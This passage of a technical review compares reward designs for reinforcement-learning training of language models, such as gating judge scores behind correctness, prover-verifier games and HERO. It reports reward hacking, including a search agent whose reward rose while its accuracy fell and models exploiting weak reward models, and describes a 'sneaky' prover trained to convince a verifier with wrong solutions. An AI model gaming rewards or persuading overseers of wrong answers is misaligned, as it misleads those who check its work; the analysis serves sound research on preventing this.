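Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, uses a smoother gate for a search agent, after an additive reward led an earlier version to look busy while its accuracy fell. The agent's answers are short phrases, and F1 measures how well their words overlap with the reference answer. The reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,B$$

where σ is here the logistic function, not a standard deviation, and B combines a reward for using retrieved evidence with penalties for bad search habits. The multiplier on B is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.311 when F1 is 0.5, and 0.731 when F1 is 1.

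Suppose the right answer is "Marie Curie" and the agent answers "Pierre Curie". Half the words match, so F1 is 0.5. The agent has named the wrong person, but it gets 0.5 for the answer and 43% of the credit for good behaviour that a correct answer would get. Word overlap is a poor measure of how close an answer is to being right, and with a soft gate, errors in that measure also distort the credit for good behaviour.

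Verma argues that a hard gate makes the reward discontinuous and training unstable. The discontinuity argument is weak for GRPO, which uses only the reward's value for each sampled response and never differentiates it. The better argument is that an almost correct answer supported by evidence should earn more than an almost correct guess, which is sensible if "almost correct" is defined properly.

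A less obvious problem with this formula is that it also gates the penalties, so an agent is not penalized for repeated searches or malformed tool calls when F1 is 0. It would be safer to gate only the rewards.

### A bounded bonus and fixed tiers

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, do keep the penalties outside. They train a search agent to persist when a search engine misses a page because of the wording of the query. A language model marks the answer y as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The agent earns 0.9y, plus a bonus for its N tool calls:

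$$0.9y \times \min(0.005N,\ 0.15)$$

A completely wrong answer gets no bonus, however long the agent searched. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, when a fully correct answer gets 0.135 on top of its 0.9 and a half-correct answer gets 0.0675 on top of its 0.45. The half-correct answer's total of 0.5175 is still below the 0.675 that an answer marked 0.75 gets without a bonus. The same holds at every level, so extra searching can't raise an answer's reward above that of a better answer.

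The penalties can undo this ranking. The format penalty can reach 0.4 and the repetition penalty 0.5, so a fully correct answer with ten detected repetitions and no bonus drops to 0.4, below a half-correct answer with no penalties. Even with the gate, an agent that already has the right answer can easily earn the bonus by making more tool calls.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, want their agent to search only when it needs to. Their reward has fixed tiers:

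| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Invalid output | $r_{\text{inv}}$ |
| Valid but wrong | $r_{\text{wrong}}$ |
| Correct, after searching | $1 + \lambda d(1-b) - \eta k$ |
| Correct, without searching | $1 + \alpha b$ |

Here b estimates whether the model could have answered without searching, and d estimates whether its answer would change if someone deleted the retrieved text. The value of k is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. The coefficients λ and α are not negative, so the lowest possible reward for a correct answer is 1 − η. Every correct answer therefore outranks every wrong one, and every wrong one outranks every invalid output, as long as

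$$r_{\text{inv}} < r_{\text{wrong}} < 1 - \eta$$

This is the hard gate's guarantee with a penalty included, and the developer can check it before training starts.

During training, small classifiers estimate b and d from the model's internal activations, instead of a judge reading the responses. Cheng and colleagues calibrate the classifiers by having the model answer without search and by deleting retrieved text to see whether its answer changes. Training alters the activations, so they refit the classifiers periodically.

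### Prover–verifier training

The idea of rewarding a model for being both correct and convincing predates these designs. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built on a game that Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, solves grade-school mathematics problems, and a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The prover should convince the verifier with correct solutions when it plays the "helpful" role and with incorrect ones when it plays the "sneaky" role.

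Training alternates between the verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the prover, which then learns to convince it. The sneaky prover's solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once should stop working. A rubric judge usually lacks this protection because it stays the same while the model learns its weaknesses.

In theory, the helpful prover's reward should meet two conditions: every correct solution earns more than every incorrect one, and among correct solutions the more convincing ones earn more. A hard gate does both. Kirchner and colleagues tested one, which gives a correct solution the verifier's score and an incorrect one −2. But they used a different reward for their main results. It subtracts the average verifier score from each solution's score and then applies these rules to the helpful prover:

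- A correct solution with an above-average score earns the difference.
- An incorrect solution with an above-average score earns minus the difference.
- Any other solution earns −1, whether or not it is correct.

In the same group of four, with q as the verifier's score, the average is 0.4. The correct but terse answer is below average, so it earns −1, as do the two poor ones. The persuasive wrong answer is 0.5 above average and earns −0.5, the highest reward of the four. Kirchner and colleagues accepted this departure from the theory because putting convincingness first helped training converge. This choice is more reasonable with a verifier that keeps learning from persuasive wrong answers than with a fixed judge.

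The gated version did worse at making the verifier harder to fool. The sneaky prover did not consistently need more training steps to succeed from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two provers quickly adopted different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness. The researchers also reused a data mixture they had tuned for the other reward. These results are weak evidence against gating in ordinary training, which has no sneaky prover.

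In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), training on correctness alone gave the best accuracy but made solutions hard to follow, and people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The main method, training with the verifier, kept solutions readable but achieved only half the gain in accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracy at 60% with the verifier and 80% without.

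In Kim and Lee's own, smaller experiment, a model trained only to solve problems reached 57.0% accuracy, and one trained with a similar prover–verifier method reached 22.3%. They then left the first model unchanged and trained a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. Accuracy was 56.9%, which avoided nearly all of the loss seen with the prover–verifier method. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions clearer, and they note that their prover–verifier model may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

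These figures don't measure the cost of a hard gate, because the main reward could rank a wrong answer above a correct one. But a hard gate can also trade accuracy for style. Its guarantee applies to individual responses, while training favours whichever way of writing earns more on average. Suppose a model can answer a problem tersely, with an 80% chance of being correct and a judge score of 0.3, or with a full explanation, with a 60% chance and a judge score of 0.9. At w = 0.5, the average rewards are

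$$0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.52 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6 \times 0.95 = 0.57$$

so the gate favours the less accurate style. For the accurate style to win, w has to be below 0.4. With additive mixing, it would have to be below 0.25.

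## Experiments that compare gating with adding

Four projects each trained models with both a gated and an ungated version of the same reward, in setups that have little in common. Verma covers the longest series of runs, which led to the smooth F1 gate.

| Project | Model and task | Answer check | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, writing programs | Unit tests | A trained reward model rates the reasoning |
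| Zhang and colleagues | 4 billion, searching the web | A language model compares the answer with a reference | A language model applies a rubric |
| *GDPO* | 7 billion, competition mathematics | A program compares the answer with a reference | A program checks the response's length |
| Verma | 4 billion, answering questions by search | Word overlap with a reference (F1) | Rules score the use of evidence and tools |

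Only one of the four experiments uses a rubric. The other three provide only indirect evidence about rubrics, but they help separate the effect of gating from the faults of any particular judge.

### Code generation with a reasoning score

Fan and colleagues compared three rewards for training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct: their hard gate, the soft gate based on the pass rate, and direct addition, which adds the reasoning score q to every program's reward. Apart from the format reward, direct addition matches additive mixing at w = 0.5.

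The researchers trained a model with each reward for 500 steps and tracked its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The hard gate did best and direct addition did worst. They published the results only as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

In the main run with direct addition, the average reasoning score climbed to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while accuracy stagnated. In the main run with the hard gate, the score rose slowly and stayed moderate while accuracy improved. In the perfect-squares example, the gated model's sound reasoning scored only 0.22 and the reasoning that missed negative numbers scored 0.06, so an average near 1.0 after 50 steps probably means that the model had found something the reward model overrates.

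The lasting harm is a little odd. If every response scores close to 1.0, q hardly varies within a group, and the advantages should depend almost entirely on the test results. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be the reason. When every program in a group fails, this division magnifies whatever small differences in q remain. On hard problems, the model would then keep learning only the reward model's preferences. Fan and colleagues don't test this explanation. They attribute the poor result to noisy scores on incorrect programs, which the model could exploit.

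The reward model's scores were noisy. On 219 hand-checked pairs of reasoning processes, it picked the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%, so the task is hard for much larger models too.

A better judge might not have made adding work, because good reasoning and working code are only loosely related. Fan and colleagues had a larger model write solutions to contest problems and GPT-4o-mini classify the reasoning behind them. They kept 33,146 solutions whose code followed the stated reasoning. Of those with flawless reasoning, 27.2% passed the tests, compared with 23.3% of those with flawed reasoning. With so many solutions, this is strong statistical evidence that reasoning matters, as the researchers say. But reasoning was flawless in 34% of the failing programs, compared with 38% of the passing ones, so a judge that reproduced these classifications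 exactly would give full reasoning credit to about a third of the failures.

In the full training run of 1,600 steps, the gated reward raised the average of nine benchmark scores from 50.4 to 58.5, while a reward for tests and format alone raised it to 54.9. The difference shows the benefit of a gated judge over no judge, but there was no additive run of that length to compare. The LiveCodeBench percentages correspond to 46 of 166 problems solved by the gated model and 39 by the other. Both models solved seven of the 72 hard problems, so the gated model's lead came from the easy and medium ones.

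That is consistent with the arithmetic, since a gated score can't affect a group with fewer than two correct responses, but it could also be chance. With a different starting model, Qwen3-4B, the gated version solved nine hard problems, and the version with neither gating nor a judge solved eight.

Gating the judge's score still allows other kinds of partial credit. In a shorter experiment of 400 steps, Fan and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for passing all tests, −0.3 for failing some, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. The model trained with this reward alone solved 40 of the 166 problems, compared with 42 for the gated reasoning reward and 45 for the two combined. The differences are small, but they suggest that a developer can use a program to distinguish between failures without having the judge score them.

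### Search agents with a rubric

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 832 example searches, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 2,234 synthetic questions, with eight attempts per question. DeepSeek-v3.2 applied the rubric and checked the agent's answer against a reference. The gate therefore depends on a language model's judgment, though matching a short answer to a reference is much easier than evaluating an argument.

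They tested the agents on BrowseComp (a set of difficult web-search questions), its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, and two smaller sets, xbench-DeepSearch and GAIA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| Answer check only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
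| Rubric credit for every attempt, w = 0.3 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |
| Gated, w = 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Gated, w = 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| Gated, w = 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |

The agent that received rubric credit for every attempt finished below its starting point on all four benchmarks. It also finished below the agent trained on the answer check alone, though usually by only a little. Most of the gap between gating and adding came from the gated rubric's improvement over the answer check. On xbench-DeepSearch, for example, gating scored 12.7 points higher than the answer check alone, while adding scored 1.0 point lower.

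Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the mechanism shown in the earlier arithmetic, in which some wrong attempts get a positive advantage. This happens when a group contains few correct attempts or many attempts that run over the length limit, and both are common early in training. At w = 0.3, with one correct attempt in eight, a wrong attempt gets a positive advantage if its rubric score is more than 0.29 above the group's mean. Dividing each rubric score by the group's highest makes this threshold easier to reach.

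Overlong attempts make it even easier for a wrong attempt to gain probability, because they earn 0 whatever their rubric score. Suppose one correct attempt earns 1.00, one wrong attempt earns 0.18 for its evidence, and six weaker wrong attempts earn 0.09 each. The mean is about 0.22, so the attempt with 0.18 loses probability. If the six weaker attempts exceed the length limit, the mean falls to about 0.15, and the attempt with 0.18 gains probability.

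The judge was fairly accurate, at least at the start. Before reinforcement learning, people reviewed its work on ten searches by a larger agent and found it right about 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 rubric items. Ten searches is a small sample, and training had not yet given the agent an incentive to exploit the judge. But adding rubric credit can do harm even when the judge is right. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who grew up in a certain town, trained as a doctor and won a certain prize. An agent that names a novelist who meets only the first two conditions, with proper citations, correctly receives two thirds of the rubric credit. Adding that credit to the reward can make the agent more likely to give the wrong answer again.

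Credit for wrong answers doesn't always have this effect. E-GRPO, which gives wrong attempts credit for finding entities on an annotated list, outperformed the answer check alone on three of the four benchmarks.

The training curves help explain why the gated rubric was so useful. Agents trained on the answer check alone made fewer and fewer tool calls. They learned to find an answer from the last few clues in a question and skip the rest. Gated agents searched less at first, but then began to search more. In a 30-billion-parameter version of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared agents on BrowseComp questions that all of them had solved. The gated agent cited 4.3 pages per question and established 5.2 of the roughly ten facts in the rubric, while the agent trained on the answer check alone cited 3.5 pages and established 4.0. They didn't train an ungated version at this size.

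The exact scores in the table warrant caution, partly because they all come from tests with a context of 128,000 tokens, twice the length used in training. At the training length, the answer check alone improved the agent on all four benchmarks, so the table partly measures how well each agent uses the extra context. The effect of w is also uneven. At w = 0.1, the gated agent did worse on BrowseComp than the agent with no rubric reward, and GAIA scores rose by 3.9 points and then fell by 7.8 as w increased. Each score on the three smaller benchmarks is an average of three evaluations, which reduces noise from variation in the agent's answers but not from differences between training runs. The researchers report no repeat training runs.

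The experiments tested addition only at w = 0.3, the weight that worked best for the gate. With eight attempts per question, a weight of 1/8 or less would have kept wrong attempts from being reinforced whenever at least one attempt was correct. An ungated run at w = 0.1 would have tested whether a small weight is enough without the gate.

### A length limit as the second reward

The experiment in *GDPO* uses no judge. The second reward is 1 if a response is at most 4,000 tokens long and 0 otherwise. A program can measure length perfectly, so a response can't earn this reward by sounding persuasive. If gating still makes a difference, the cause must be the structure of the reward.

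*GDPO* mainly proposes a different way of combining rewards, and this affects how well the gate works. Like the remedy Ichihara and colleagues used for translation, the method standardises each reward separately within the group before adding the results, with optional weights. It then standardises the sums across the batch of prompts. This second step keeps the advantages at a stable size when a developer adds more rewards, and some runs failed to converge without it.

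Separate normalisation preserves distinctions that ordinary GRPO loses. For example, a group might have two responses and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, with the worse response earning nothing. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −1 and +1 whether the better response earns one reward or both. With separate normalisation, if the better response earns both, the advantages are −2 and +2 before the batch step.

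The best-replicated results in *GDPO* are for separate normalisation, not the gate. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with rewards for correct calls and for format, and averaged the results over five runs. Separate normalisation raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When the only change was to remove GRPO's division by the standard deviation, correct formatting ended at 0%.

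Separate normalisation does not stop wrong answers from earning the second reward. Suppose a group contains one long correct answer, one short wrong answer and two long wrong answers. If the two rewards have equal weights, the short wrong answer gets the same advantage as the correct one with either method. A gate removes the short wrong answer's length reward. Its advantage is then negative with either method, because a wrong answer has the lowest possible value on both rewards.

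To compare gating with reweighting, the researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-7B for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. They kept the weight of the correctness reward at 1, set the weight of the length reward to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, and tried each setting with and without a gate. The table shows the results for length weights of 1 and 0.25. AIME is a US mathematics competition, and its 2024 papers contain 30 problems. The average covers AIME and four other mathematics benchmarks. "Too long" is the percentage of responses over 4,000 tokens.

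| Method | Length reward | Weight | AIME accuracy | AIME too long | Average accuracy | Average too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 55.4 | 85.6 | 68.0 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary GRPO | Added | 1 | 50.2 | 2.1 | 68.3 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary GRPO | Added | 0.25 | 53.3 | 4.9 | 68.8 | 2.1 |
| Ordinary GRPO | Gated | 1 | 53.3 | 29.2 | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | Gated | 0.25 | 56.8 | 51.2 | 70.6 | 20.2 |
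| Separate normalisation | Added | 1 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 68.8 | 0.2 |
| Separate normalisation | Added | 0.25 | 54.7 | 3.9 | 69.3 | 1.6 |
| Separate normalisation | Gated | 1 | 57.7 | 12.3 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Separate normalisation | Gated | 0.25 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 71.2 | 13.8 |

With separate normalisation and a weight of 1, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. Reducing the weight to 0.25 without a gate raised accuracy only to 54.7%. *GDPO* concludes that gating prioritises correctness more reliably than reweighting does.

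In ordinary GRPO, one comparison favors adding over gating. Adding the length reward at a weight of 0.25 gave the same AIME accuracy as gating it at a weight of 1, but 4.9% of responses were too long with adding, compared with 29.2% with gating. Adding also gave a slightly better five-benchmark average. A developer who wanted short answers and had to use ordinary GRPO would have done better to lower the weight than to gate the reward at full weight.

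The tested weights also don't go low enough to show whether gating works better than a smaller weight under separate normalisation. At 0.25, the lowest weight tested, the ungated model still exceeded the length limit much less often than the gated one. A weight of 0.1 or 0.05 might have allowed as many long responses and recovered as much accuracy. But longer responses can't fully explain the gated model's accuracy, because at a weight of 1, gated GRPO wrote more than twice as many overlong AIME responses as the gated model with separate normalisation and was less accurate.

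The training curves resemble those from the programming experiment. Without a gate, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, and its correctness fell at first. With the gate, correctness dipped only slightly before recovering. In both experiments, the model learned to earn the easier reward first.

Developers should expect drawbacks like the extra length on AIME when they gate other qualities too. A wrong answer earns no credit for being short, so on problems that the model usually gets wrong, training rarely rewards it for being brief. Gating a clarity score would probably have the same effect, and the model might write least clearly on the problems where a reader most needs help spotting a mistake.

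An ungated reward can also be fairly harmless if it measures a step towards the right answer. In programming runs with the same 7-billion-parameter model, *GDPO* added an ungated reward for code that runs without errors. This is closer to the main goal than brevity is, because a program that crashes can't pass its tests. With ordinary GRPO, the average share of tests passed rose on three of four problem sets, and on one of them, CodeContests, the share of programs with errors fell from 14.1% to 3.9%. With separate normalisation, errors also fell sharply on CodeContests, but the share of tests passed declined on all four sets, by between 0.2 and 3.3 points. *GDPO* didn't try gating this reward.

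### A search agent on a small budget

Verma used one or a few GPUs to train a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Verma trained the agent with LoRA, which updates a small add-on instead of the whole model. The original reward summed five terms: F1 for the answer, a bonus for grounding, and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Grounding measured how much of the answer's wording appeared in the retrieved passages, so an agent could earn the bonus by copying the wrong name from a relevant page.

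At step 500, the agent matched the reference answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50 and its grounding score to about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302 as its responses grew to the length limit. Verma doubled the limit and the run collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the cause.

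The agent's reward rose while its answers got worse. The book's figures show that it made about one query per question at step 1,000. It searched, copied something from the results and stopped. The book describes the agent as having learned to look busy, but it looks more like the agent had learned to avoid penalties.

Verma then multiplied the four secondary terms by the smooth gate, and reports that the reward hacking stopped. Later tests each changed one part of the final recipe's reward or training method. Without the gate, the run "survives but worse", with no repeat of the earlier collapse. The final recipe also included Clip-Cov, a technique that limits updates to the tokens most responsible for making a model's output too uniform. Adding the terms therefore probably didn't cause the original collapse by itself. The book concludes only that the gate improves training quality but isn't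 needed for a run to survive.

In the same series, training on F1 alone collapsed at around step 600, with the agent making excessive tool calls, so the secondary terms were useful. The worst variant replaced the smooth gate with a constant one. If the constant simply multiplies the secondary terms, this variant also adds them, only with a different weight, and the difference between the two ungated runs shows how much the weight matters.

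The accuracy figures are unreliable. Two evaluations of the same final checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma has not found the cause. This 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall between steps 500 and 1,000. Other settings also had large effects. Letting the agent take four turns per question raised accuracy on multi-step questions by about 15 points, more than any change to the reward did.

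After trying the gate, Verma tested standardising each of the five terms separately. The book calls this method GDPO too, but it is Verma's own variant, not NVIDIA's. None of the four versions beat the gated sum. One failed with all five terms, one was unstable, one ran out of memory at about step 213 without learning anything, and one had learned nothing by step 250.

Verma gives two reasons. First, standardising the terms makes correctness count no more than, say, avoiding repeated searches. Second, the terms are related. An agent that searches thoroughly tends to ground its answers better but also costs more, so these effects partly cancel out.

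At first glance this contradicts *GDPO*, where separate normalisation helped. The number of rewards may account for much of the difference. If n uncorrelated rewards each have the same standard deviation and weight, the correlation between any one of them and the total is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Correctness has a correlation of 0.71 with the total when there are two rewards, as in the length experiment, but only 0.45 when there are five. In the two-reward case, gating the length reward strengthens the correlation further, because only correct answers can then earn either reward. Verma tried a gate, but that version ran out of memory, so there is no finished run to compare. A developer who wants to standardise many rubric criteria separately should at least give correctness a much larger weight.

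### Weights, repeat runs and a result for rubrics alone

Gating may have done better in these experiments partly because it reduces the judge's total influence by removing the judge's score from every wrong response. A lower w would also reduce that influence. Fan and colleagues tried addition at only one weight, as did Zhang and colleagues. Only the length experiment varied the weight for both versions. There, at equal weights, gating gave a higher average accuracy than adding in seven of eight pairs and the same accuracy in the eighth, but it always produced more overlong responses.

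Chance is harder to rule out. Verma gives a standard formula for the number of training runs each version needs before a real difference of Δ is likely to show up:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

s is the standard deviation between repeat runs, and the constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the book's own work, s is about 5 percentage points. At that level, detecting the 4.6-point gain on AIME would take about 19 runs per version, and detecting the 4.2-point difference between gating and adding on BrowseComp would take about 22. The 13.7-point difference on xbench-DeepSearch would take only two or three. Training may vary less in other projects, but the programming, web-search and length comparisons all give a single result for each setting, so their variation between runs can't be estimated.

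Another, less technical source of bias is that the people who ran each comparison were developing or recommending a gated method and included the additive version for contrast. People tend to spend more time tuning the method they hope will work. The models were also small, with 4 to 7 billion parameters. A larger model might find correct answers often enough that persuasive wrong ones matter less, or it might be better at writing persuasive wrong answers.

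*APTER* (2026) trained models with rubrics written for each question and based on expert frameworks. With the GRPO settings held fixed, replacing a right-or-wrong reward with the rubric score alone improved results on three mathematics benchmarks, and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 37.75 to 41.63, even though the judge could give credit to wrong answers. The comparison includes no gated version, which might have done better still, but it shows that judge credit for wrong answers needn't ruin accuracy when the rubric tracks the steps that lead to the right one.

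The case for gating is fairly strong because the four experiments agree even though they used different second scores. Adding did worse with a reward model that was barely better than guessing, with a rubric judge that was right about 95% of the time, and with a length check that made no mistakes. The shared problem seems to be that the second reward was easier to earn than the reward for a correct answer, so better judges alone are unlikely to make adding safe. A low enough weight might. A simple experiment could test this by comparing the two methods with the same rubric judge and model, several runs of each method, and an additive weight of no more than one divided by the group size.

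## Using judge scores to rank answers of equal correctness

With addition or a gate, the developer must decide how much weight to give a good judge score relative to a correct answer. Tie-breaking in principle avoids this decision, because the judge's score only orders responses that the answer check rates the same. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

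### Correctness first, judge second

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the order over policies. A policy is a complete way of behaving, which for a language model means the probabilities it gives to every possible response. Let $J_c(\pi)$ be the accuracy of a policy π and $J_q(\pi)$ its average judge score. With a tolerance τ, the aim is to

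$$\text{maximise } J_q(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_c(\pi') - \tau$$

If τ is 0, the judge's score affects only the choice among policies tied for the highest accuracy. A positive τ lets training trade a little accuracy for a better judge score.

Skalse and colleagues prove that several algorithms converge to such a policy. One proof, for problems with finitely many states and actions, requires a tolerance smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, which developers generally can't know in advance. Another of their algorithms, better suited to neural networks, trains on the first reward and, more slowly, on the second, while a penalty keeps the first near the level already reached.

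Tie-breaking methods for language models are cruder. They order the responses within a group and then apply GRPO, which is a weaker condition than Skalse and colleagues' definition. In the earlier example, a hard gate at w = 0.5 ranked every correct response above every wrong one, yet it favoured full explanations that were right 60% of the time over terse answers that were right 80% of the time. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the terse policy would rank higher at any tolerance below 20 percentage points.

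### Ranking only the correct answers

The more cautious form of tie-breaking leaves every wrong answer at 0 and has the judge rank the correct ones. This method is close to a hard gate, except that the judge compares responses instead of scoring each one separately.

*Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) used this method to train a model on questions about images. The researchers had noticed that training on the answer check alone produced responses whose reasoning contradicted their answers. In one response, the reasoning arrived at X = −11, but the model gave 10 as its final answer. Because 10 was correct, the response earned full reward.

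Their judge reads all the correct responses to a prompt at once and sorts them into tiers, with ties allowed. A response scores one point for each correct response in a lower tier and half a point for each of the others in its own tier. Dividing by the number of other correct responses gives a score s between 0 and 1. The reward is then

$$R = c\,(0.5 + s)$$

if at least two responses are correct, and just c otherwise. In the fraction problem, a judge that ranked A (correct and well explained) above D (the bare answer) and D above B (which cancels the 6s) would give them 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. C, with its slip in the division, would earn 0.

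These rewards add up to the number of correct responses, so the group's mean is p, the fraction correct. A wrong response therefore has a negative advantage whenever any response is correct. A correct response loses probability only if its reward is below p, which can happen only when more than half the group is correct.

But this scheme also favors the less accurate of the two writing styles. Suppose half the answers in a large group are terse, half explain fully, and the judge always ranks the explanations higher. A correct terse answer then earns about 0.79 and a correct explanation about 1.29. Terse answers are correct 80% of the time and explanations 60%, so their average rewards are about 0.63 and 0.77.

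Accuracy rose anyway in the experiment. Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with eight responses per prompt and tested it on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. The stricter measure in the table counts a correct answer only if a judge model rates the reasoning as supporting it.

| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0 | 47.3 |
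| Answer check only | 53.6 | 47.4 |
| Check plus a trained model's step scores | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Check plus separate judge scores | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Check plus ranking of correct answers | 55.9 | 54.7 |

The answer check alone improved accuracy but not the number of answers with sound support, while ranking improved both. On open-ended questions, both methods reached 44.7% accuracy, but 14.7% of responses had inconsistent reasoning with the check alone, compared with 2.8% with ranking. This reduction is the clearest benefit of ranking correct answers in the experiment, because the answer check could not provide it.

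The comparison with separate judge scores is harder to interpret. The judge that scored responses separately also rated wrong ones, and the researchers added its score at full strength, which is equivalent to additive mixing at w = 0.5. So the last two rows differ both in how the judge works and in whether wrong answers earn credit. The ranking judge also saw the reference answer, which the other judge's instructions didn't include. Adding the judge's score did not reduce accuracy here.

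How the researchers turned ranks into rewards made little difference. Four formulas gave between 53.2% and 54.7% on the stricter measure.

### Narrow bands on both sides of the check

The more ambitious kind of tie-breaking ranks the wrong answers too. HERO, which Tao and colleagues developed at Meta, confines judge scores to one narrow band around 1 for correct responses and another around 0 for wrong ones. For each prompt, the program

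1. splits the group into correct and wrong responses;
2. finds the lowest and highest judge score in each part;
3. rescales the scores in each part so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1;
4. shrinks the results to fit the two bands.

Let $\tilde{q}$ be the rescaled score from step 3, and let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be half the widths of the bands for wrong and correct responses. The reward is

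$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - h_1 + 2h_1\tilde{q} & \text{if } c = 1 \\ -h_0 + 2h_0\tilde{q} & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

The bands don't overlap as long as $h_0 + h_1 < 1$. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states the same condition for a similar method that trains programming agents. HERO uses ±0.05 for problems whose answers are easy to check and ±0.1 for the rest.

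Here is the group from the hard problem again, with bands of ±0.05.

| Response | c | q | HERO reward | Advantage | Advantage with a gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but terse | 1 | 0.3 | 0.95 | +1.72 | +1.73 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0 | 0.9 | 0.05 | −0.42 | −0.58 |
| Poor and wrong | 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.65 | −0.58 |
| Poor and wrong | 0 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.65 | −0.58 |

The correct response is the only one in its part, so the formula gives it 0.95, the bottom of its band. The persuasive wrong answer loses probability, but less than the two poor ones do.

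That isn't guaranteed, however. When both bands have the same half-width h, the formula simplifies to

$$R = c - h + 2h\tilde{q}$$

Adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the standardised advantages. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) gives this as an exact identity. HERO is therefore the same as additive mixing with the rescaled score and a weight of

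$$w = \frac{2h}{1+2h}$$

which is 1/11 for bands of ±0.05 and 1/6 for bands of ±0.1. The earlier limit on additive mixing then applies. With one correct answer in the group, a wrong answer can gain probability if the group has more than 11 responses, or more than six with the wider bands.

For example, suppose 16 responses include one correct answer, one persuasive wrong answer and 14 poor ones. With bands of ±0.05, the persuasive wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.13. That is far below the +1.92 it got from additive mixing at w = 0.5, but it is still positive even though the answer ranks below the correct one. HERO's runs with an 8-billion-parameter model used groups of 16. Its runs with a 4-billion-parameter model used groups of eight, which is small enough to make this advantage negative with the narrower bands but not with the wider ones.

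Narrow bands do protect accuracy in the comparison of writing styles. The average reward of a policy with accuracy $p_1$ is at least $p_1 - h$, and that of a policy with accuracy $p_2$ is at most $p_2 + h$. The first therefore earns more whenever

$$p_1 - p_2 > 2h$$

With bands of ±0.05, a lead of more than 10 percentage points in accuracy always produces a higher average reward, so 2h acts much like Skalse and colleagues' tolerance. In the example, the terse answers average 0.75 and the explanations 0.65. This guarantee applies to the rewards before GRPO divides them by each group's standard deviation.

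The price of narrow bands is that they do little about bad methods that reach the right answer. In the fraction problem, the four schemes give these advantages:

| Response | Added, w = 0.5 | Gated, w = 0.5 | Correct answers ranked | HERO, ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and well explained | +1.60 | +1.23 | +1.34 | +0.70 |
| D: the bare answer | +0.08 | +0.37 | +0.45 | +0.55 |
| B: cancels the 6s | −0.71 | −0.08 | −0.45 | +0.48 |
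| C: sound method with a slip | −0.97 | −1.53 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

HERO reinforces B's invalid method almost as strongly as the answer check alone does. To discourage such methods, a developer would need a wider band for correct answers or a ranking like Jia and colleagues'.

HERO also gives extra weight to prompts on which the judge's scores vary a lot. Let S be the standard deviation of the judge's raw scores for a prompt and $\bar{S}$ its running average. The multiplier is

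$$M = M_{\min} + \frac{M_{\max} - M_{\min}}{1 + e^{-k(S - \bar{S})}}$$

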